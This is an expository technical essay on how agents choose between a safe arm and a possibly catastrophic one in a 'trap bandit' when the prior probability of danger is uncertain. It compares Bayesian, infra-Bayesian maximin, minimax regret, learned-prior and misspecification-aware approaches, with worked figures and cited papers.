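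The outcome of such a check can depend on the data. Suppose an expert says that an unknown quantity is equally likely to be above or below 0 and has a 50% chance of lying between −1 and 1. A normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution both fit this description, but the Cauchy gives extreme values much more probability. If a measurement with a standard error of 1 comes out at 1, the estimate is 0.69 with the normal prior and 0.52 with the Cauchy. If it comes out at 10, the estimates are 6.87 and 9.80.

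In the trap bandit, the designer only needs to compare the ends of the range of defensible priors with the threshold, which is about 6.2% for a farsighted agent with 100 steps. If the range runs from 10% to 90%, the agent should avoid the risky arm under every prior in it, so narrowing the range would not change the decision. A range from 2% to 20% is much narrower but crosses the threshold, so the decision depends on which prior the designer chooses.

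We can use the cost formula to calculate the most an agent can lose by not knowing the true frequency. An agent that avoids the risky arm loses at most 27 per run, when the frequency is 2%, and an agent that tries the arm loses at most 90, when the frequency is 20%. To the designer, learning the frequency is therefore worth at most this maximum loss multiplied by the number of worlds the agent will face.

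The evidence could come from accident records, an advisor, or watching someone else take the risk. About 130 uneventful pulls by another agent in the same world would bring the whole range below the threshold. One catastrophe would raise the probability of danger to 100% for every prior in the range.

Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that robustness and learning partly conflict when the analyst looks for the worst prior after seeing the data. Tightly restricting how probable each model can make the data keeps the answers stable, but the analyst then learns nothing from the data. Relaxing the restriction makes learning possible but also makes the answers brittle, meaning that a small change in the prior can alter them greatly.

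A class of priors can be too broad for learning. If the prior probability of danger ranges from 0% to 100%, that range stays the same however many uneventful pulls the agent sees. If it ranges from 2% to 20%, evidence moves both ends. Brittleness is not a problem in the trap bandit because there are only two fully specified worlds, and an analyst can vary their weights but cannot invent a world to fit the data.

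### Acting without a probability of danger

If the range crosses the threshold and no more evidence is available, the designer could still pick a single probability from the range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticises this habit in policy research, where analysts often commit to one of several theories that the evidence cannot distinguish. One result is "dueling certitudes", Manski's term for contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. Priors of 0.01 and 0.99 for the same unknown world would be an example.

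Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that nobody can reasonably express as a probability. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that face this kind of uncertainty as well as the ordinary kind. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built for the trap bandit assigns probabilities to the order of the arms but not to whether the world is safe or dangerous. It uses maximin, so it chooses the plan whose worst expected result is best.

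The agent calculates the value of a plan under each of its hypotheses as

value = λ × expected reward + b

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. The agent scores each plan by its lowest value across all hypotheses and chooses the plan with the highest score.

After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's λ by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation. It also adds to b the reward expected under that hypothesis from the outcomes that did not happen. It then rescales all the values in the same way, which leaves their order unchanged. If the agent has only ordinary uncertainty, this gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

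A modified trap bandit shows why b matters. Suppose the agent pulls only once, and the lower-paying arm is worth 0.1 in a safe world and 0.3 in a dangerous one. Before the pull, a light turns green in half of safe worlds and in 1% of dangerous ones. If the light turns red instead, the agent pulls the lower-paying arm. The table shows the calculated values after a green light.

| Choice | Value in a safe world | Value in a dangerous world | Lower of the two |
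|---|---|---|---|
| Risky arm | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.40 | 0.01 × (−9.3) + 0.297 = 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Lower-paying arm | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.297 = 0.30 | 0.10 |

The second term in each sum is b, the value of the red-light outcomes. If the agent has to pick one arm outright, it picks the risky one. It would have planned the same choice before seeing the light, because taking the risk only on green had the better worst case. An agent that left out the red-light outcomes would compare −9.3 with 0.1 and abandon its plan.

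In the original trap bandit, the lower-paying arm is worth 0.3 in both types of world. Any plan that might pull the risky arm in a dangerous world has a worst case below 0.3 per step, so the agent avoids that arm once it knows the order. Watching someone else make a million uneventful pulls would not change this, because a dangerous world could still produce them by chance. A greedy Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.99 would start pulling the arm after watching about 774 uneventful pulls.

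### The infra-Bayesian agent compared with a cautious prior

This caution leads to high regret when danger is rare. In the simulations where 1% of worlds were dangerous, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The 95th percentiles were 40 and 4.8, respectively. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent had one in 1.5% of runs. The medians don't reflect these rare losses, and the calculated gap between the average regrets is somewhat smaller, at about 34.

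Aryal and colleagues conclude that infra-Bayesian agents match or outperform Bayesian agents in dangerous worlds. Their infra-Bayesian agent clearly outperformed the Bayesian agents with a prior of 0.01, but its results were identical to those of the greedy Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.99.

A maximin agent makes the same first choice as a Bayesian agent that is certain of danger, because the dangerous world is always the worst case at that point. Whatever the agent believes about the order of the arms, neither arm is worth more in a dangerous world than in a safe one. The experiment shows that caution helps when most worlds are dangerous, but it cannot show whether ignoring the probability of danger is better than assuming a high one.

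Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues has the same limitation. One arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change at every step, perhaps because of an opponent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per step than the first arm would have paid, while an agent that always pulls the first arm could average 0.5 less than the second would have paid. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

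For any fixed problem with a finite number of plans and worlds, there is a prior under which the maximin plan has the highest expected reward, provided the agent may randomise. This follows from the minimax theorem of game theory.

However, that prior depends on the payoffs, which is the best argument for doing without one. Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.99 on danger is offered a bet that wins 1 in a dangerous world and loses 1 in a safe one. It accepts, because it expects to win 0.98. A maximin agent declines, because declining can't lose anything. To make the Bayesian agent as cautious about the bet as it is about the risky arm, its designer would have to change the prior for the bet, even though the world is the same. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem because it doesn't need a probability of danger.

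An agent that chooses the plan with the best worst case still needs a list of possible worlds, and its choices can depend heavily on that list. If the designer added a world in which every pull of either arm lost 10, all plans would have the same worst case, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one. A Bayesian agent would ignore the extra world when comparing plans, because its actions there would make no difference.

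The general theory avoids this problem by allowing ordinary weights on some hypotheses. For example, an agent could give 90% weight to the hypothesis that danger has a probability of 1%, and 10% to a hypothesis that places no constraint on that probability. In a single choice between the two arms, this agent would act as if the probability of danger were 10.9%. But the designer would then have to choose the weights.

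Researchers developed infra-Bayesianism mainly for environments too complex for any hypothesis on the agent's list to describe exactly. The trap bandit does not test this case, because every agent's list contains the true world. The implementation also handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues leave planning over several steps to future work.

### Minimising the largest regret

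Unlike maximin, the minimax regret rule accounts for what an agent gives up by being cautious. The agent finds each plan's largest expected regret across all possible worlds, then chooses the plan whose largest expected regret is smallest.

In the trap bandit, an agent that always avoids the risky arm has regret only in a safe world, while an agent that tries the arm until the first catastrophe has regret only in a dangerous world. The table gives the calculated figures for an agent that knows the order of the arms.

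| Steps in the run | Largest regret from avoiding | Largest regret from trying | Minimax regret choice | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 609 | Avoid | Avoid |
| 1,000 | 400 | 960 | Avoid | Avoid |
| 2,400 | 960 | 960 | Either | Avoid |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 960 | Try | Avoid |

An agent using minimax regret avoids the risky arm in runs shorter than about 2,400 steps and tries it in longer ones, as would a farsighted Bayesian agent with a prior of 50%. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds a similar match between minimax regret and a Bayesian rule in public policy. A planner knows how well people do under the current policy, but all it knows about a new policy is what share of them would prefer it. A maximin planner always keeps the current policy. With welfare measured from 0 to 1, a planner using minimax regret adopts the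 new policy if that share exceeds average welfare under the current one. A Bayesian planner would make the same choice if it estimated average welfare under the new policy as the midpoint of the possible range.

An agent can further reduce its largest expected regret by choosing between the two plans at random before the run. By calculation, the best probability of trying the arm equals the decision threshold for that run length. Over 100 steps, that probability is 6.2%, which lowers the largest expected regret only from 40 to 37.5. Over 2,400 steps, choosing by a fair coin toss lowers the largest expected regret from 960 to 480.

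The rule can also use partial knowledge. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* reviews methods for making decisions with a set of priors and for checking sensitivity to the prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that minimising expected regret and maximising expected reward lead to the same choice when there is only one prior. With several priors, the choices can differ because the reward a fully informed agent could expect depends on the prior.

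Suppose the probability of danger is between 2% and 35% and the run has 1,000 steps. Expected regret can reach 392 if the agent avoids the risky arm and 336 if it tries it, so an agent using minimax regret tries it. A maximin agent considers only the 35% case. In that case, trying the arm earns 76 less on average than avoiding it, so the agent avoids it.

### Learning without a single prior

In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) use minimax regret for an agent that has a prior about the world but doesn't know how reliable its data are. They reject maximin because a maximin agent would ignore its data, since the worst case is that the data are worthless. Minimax regret also counts the loss from ignoring data that turn out to be reliable.

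In the simplest case, the agent starts at 50% and gets one signal of unknown reliability, which could be anything from worthless to perfect. The correct belief would be 50% if the signal were worthless and 100% if it were perfect, so the agent minimizes its largest possible error by moving to 75%.

This caution slows learning. If the data are informative, the error of an agent that knows their quality shrinks exponentially with the number of signals. The cautious agent's error shrinks exponentially with only the square root of that number, so it needs 100 times as many signals to make the exponent 10 times as large. With enough data, the cautious agent always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence justifies.

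The agent in this model chooses its whole rule for interpreting data before seeing any. Che and colleagues note that if it instead minimised regret afresh after each result, more data would not help. The same is true in the trap bandit. Suppose an agent with 100 steps left first watches someone else pull the risky arm and sees only uneventful pulls. Both worlds are still possible, so when the agent recalculates, the largest regrets are still 40 and 609, and it avoids the arm.

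The agent does better if it plans to try the arm only after watching n uneventful pulls. The largest regret of this plan is 609 × 0.99^n, which shrinks as n grows because in a dangerous world the agent is more likely to see a catastrophe while watching and then stay away. It falls below 40 when n reaches 271.

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each probability distribution in the agent's set a weight, which multiplies the regret calculated from it. The agent learns one step at a time by lowering the weights of distributions that fit the evidence poorly. With equal starting weights on the two world types, the agent would try the risky arm after watching 271 uneventful pulls, the same number that a farsighted Bayesian agent with a prior of 50% would need.

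A standard objection to minimax regret is that an option the agent rejects can still change its choice. Suppose a third arm earns 2 per step, but in a dangerous world also has a 1% chance per pull of losing 100,000. Over 1,000 steps, the agent rejects this arm because its possible regret is enormous. But a fully informed agent would use it in a safe world, so adding it raises the largest regret to 1,700 for avoiding all risk and to 1,300 for trying the original risky arm. The agent now tries the original risky arm, which it would have avoided without the third arm.

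### Learning the prior from many worlds

If the agent will face many worlds of the same kind, it can use the early ones to estimate how common danger is. Simchowitz and colleagues propose that it explore for a number of runs, estimate the prior from the results and act on that estimate. For arms that give rewards of 0 or 1, their agent devotes an equal batch of runs to each arm and starts each run with a fixed number of pulls of that arm, whether or not they look worthwhile.

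In the trap bandit, the designer cannot know the losses from this exploration in advance, because they depend on how common danger is. A few runs are enough to reveal common danger, but if danger is rare, about 75 runs without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, that its frequency is below the 6.2% threshold.

The method fails if the agent explores only when its current estimate favours doing so. Suppose 1% of worlds are dangerous and the agent starts with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. It avoids the risky arm in the first world, so it learns nothing about whether that world is dangerous and enters the next with the same estimate. After a million worlds, it still puts the frequency at 10% and has lost about 34 in each. Seven runs on the risky arm without a catastrophe would have brought its estimate below the threshold, if it counted those worlds as safe.

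An agent that avoids only the doubtful worlds collects no data from them. In the earlier example with labels, 1% of green worlds and 9% of red worlds are dangerous. An agent that takes the risk only in green worlds may estimate their danger very accurately but learn nothing about the red ones. If it then applied its 1% estimate to red worlds, it would lose about 18 per run there.

A learned prior also contains sampling error. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025), which learns priors across a series of related tasks, allows for this with prior widening, which makes the learned prior more spread out than the data suggest so that a small sample does not make the agent overconfident. An agent in the trap bandit needs a similar allowance. If it saw no danger in its first 20 worlds and set its prior probability of danger to the observed frequency of zero, it could no longer learn from a catastrophe.

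### Switching to another learner

An agent could also start with a prior and abandon it if the results are poor. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) study this idea in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, where Bayesian investors compete with investors who use no-regret learning. No-regret learning needs no model of the market, and in the long run it does about as well per step as the best fixed investment in hindsight.

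A Bayesian investor eventually takes almost all the wealth from no-regret investors if one of the models it considers is true, but loses to them if even the closest of those models is slightly wrong. In one simulation of a million steps, the true chances of two market outcomes were 70% and 30%, but the Bayesian investor's closest model gave 80% and 20%. The Bayesian investor held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 steps. In the second half of the run, the no-regret investor held almost all of it nearly all the time.

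Easley and colleagues therefore propose a combination. The agent follows the Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret learner alongside it, and switches permanently if the Bayesian strategy's total reward falls too far behind. After t steps, the limit is

L × √(2t × log(π²t² / (6δw)))

Here L is the largest possible difference in reward on one step, w is the smallest prior weight on any model, and δ is 1 divided by the length of the run. If the true model is on the list, the chance of switching by mistake is at most δ. If it isn't, the agent's total regret exceeds that of the no-regret learner by at most the limit plus L.

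This rule would not help in the trap bandit because it requires the agent to know what both strategies would have earned at each step. An investor can work this out from market prices, but a bandit agent sees only the reward from the arm it pulls. The limit is also far too high for rare catastrophes. With a prior of 0.01 and a run of 100 steps, the limit reaches about 61,600 by the last step, so the agent would need at least 62 catastrophes before switching.

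The rule also addresses a different error, a list of models that omits the true one. Easley and colleagues want it to leave alone an agent that lists the true model but gives it too little weight. A smaller w raises the limit, so an agent with a more extreme prior waits longer before it switches.

Another proposed method is designed for environments that change during a run. After each Bayesian update, the agent adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights, so that no model becomes too improbable to recover. In the trap bandit, the addition at t = 1 would turn a 1% probability of danger into about 34%, and 99% into about 66%. The agent would avoid the risky arm in both cases, so the method replaces a wrong prior with a cautious one.

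### Becoming more cautious when predictions fail

The agent may not need a complete switch if it can adjust how much it trusts its models. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that becomes more cautious when its models explain past results poorly and less cautious when they explain them well.

For each model q on its list, the agent considers other outcome probabilities p that would be worse for it, with a penalty for being far from q. The value of an action under that model is the lowest possible value of

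expected reward under p + (1/λ) × divergence of p from q

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ measures the agent's concern that its models are wrong. The agent trusts its models when λ is close to zero, and plans for the worst outcome a model allows when λ is very large. It then averages the values over all its models, using its ordinary posterior.

The agent sets its concern after t steps to

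λ = log-likelihood ratio / (c × t)

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the best model from a wider set fits the past results than the best model on the agent's own list does. The constant c determines how quickly poor predictions make the agent cautious.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average reward is at least roughly the highest amount it could guarantee whatever the outcomes. If its list of models is nearly correct, it also does no worse than a Bayesian agent that may stop learning too early. Agents much more forgiving of poor predictions act in the long run as if their best models were true, while much more demanding agents end up using maximin.

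In the earlier trap bandit with a missing model, the agent considers hazard rates of 0.01% and 1%, but the true rate is 0.1%. With Thompson sampling, it eventually pulls the risky arm almost all the time and earns about −0.3 per step. If Lanzani's agent has a c of 0.3 and its mix of actions converges, a calculation shows that it pulls the risky arm on about half its steps and earns about 0 on average. This is the most it can guarantee, since the lower-paying arm never pays less than 0. Always avoiding the risk would earn 0.3.

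The agent alternates because its models explain one arm much better than the other. When it pulls the risky arm, catastrophes happen ten times as often as its favoured model predicts, so its concern grows until it switches to the other arm. Its models describe that arm perfectly, so its concern fades and it goes back. Lanzani explains cycles in monetary policy the same way, with a central bank that does not realise that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable.

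Lanzani's agent considers only the current step, and Lanzani notes that a farsighted version might not follow its plans. The adjustment also doesn't protect against a wrong weight on a correct model. An overcautious agent in the original trap bandit sees exactly the payouts it expects from the lower-paying arm, so its concern fades and it keeps avoiding the better arm.
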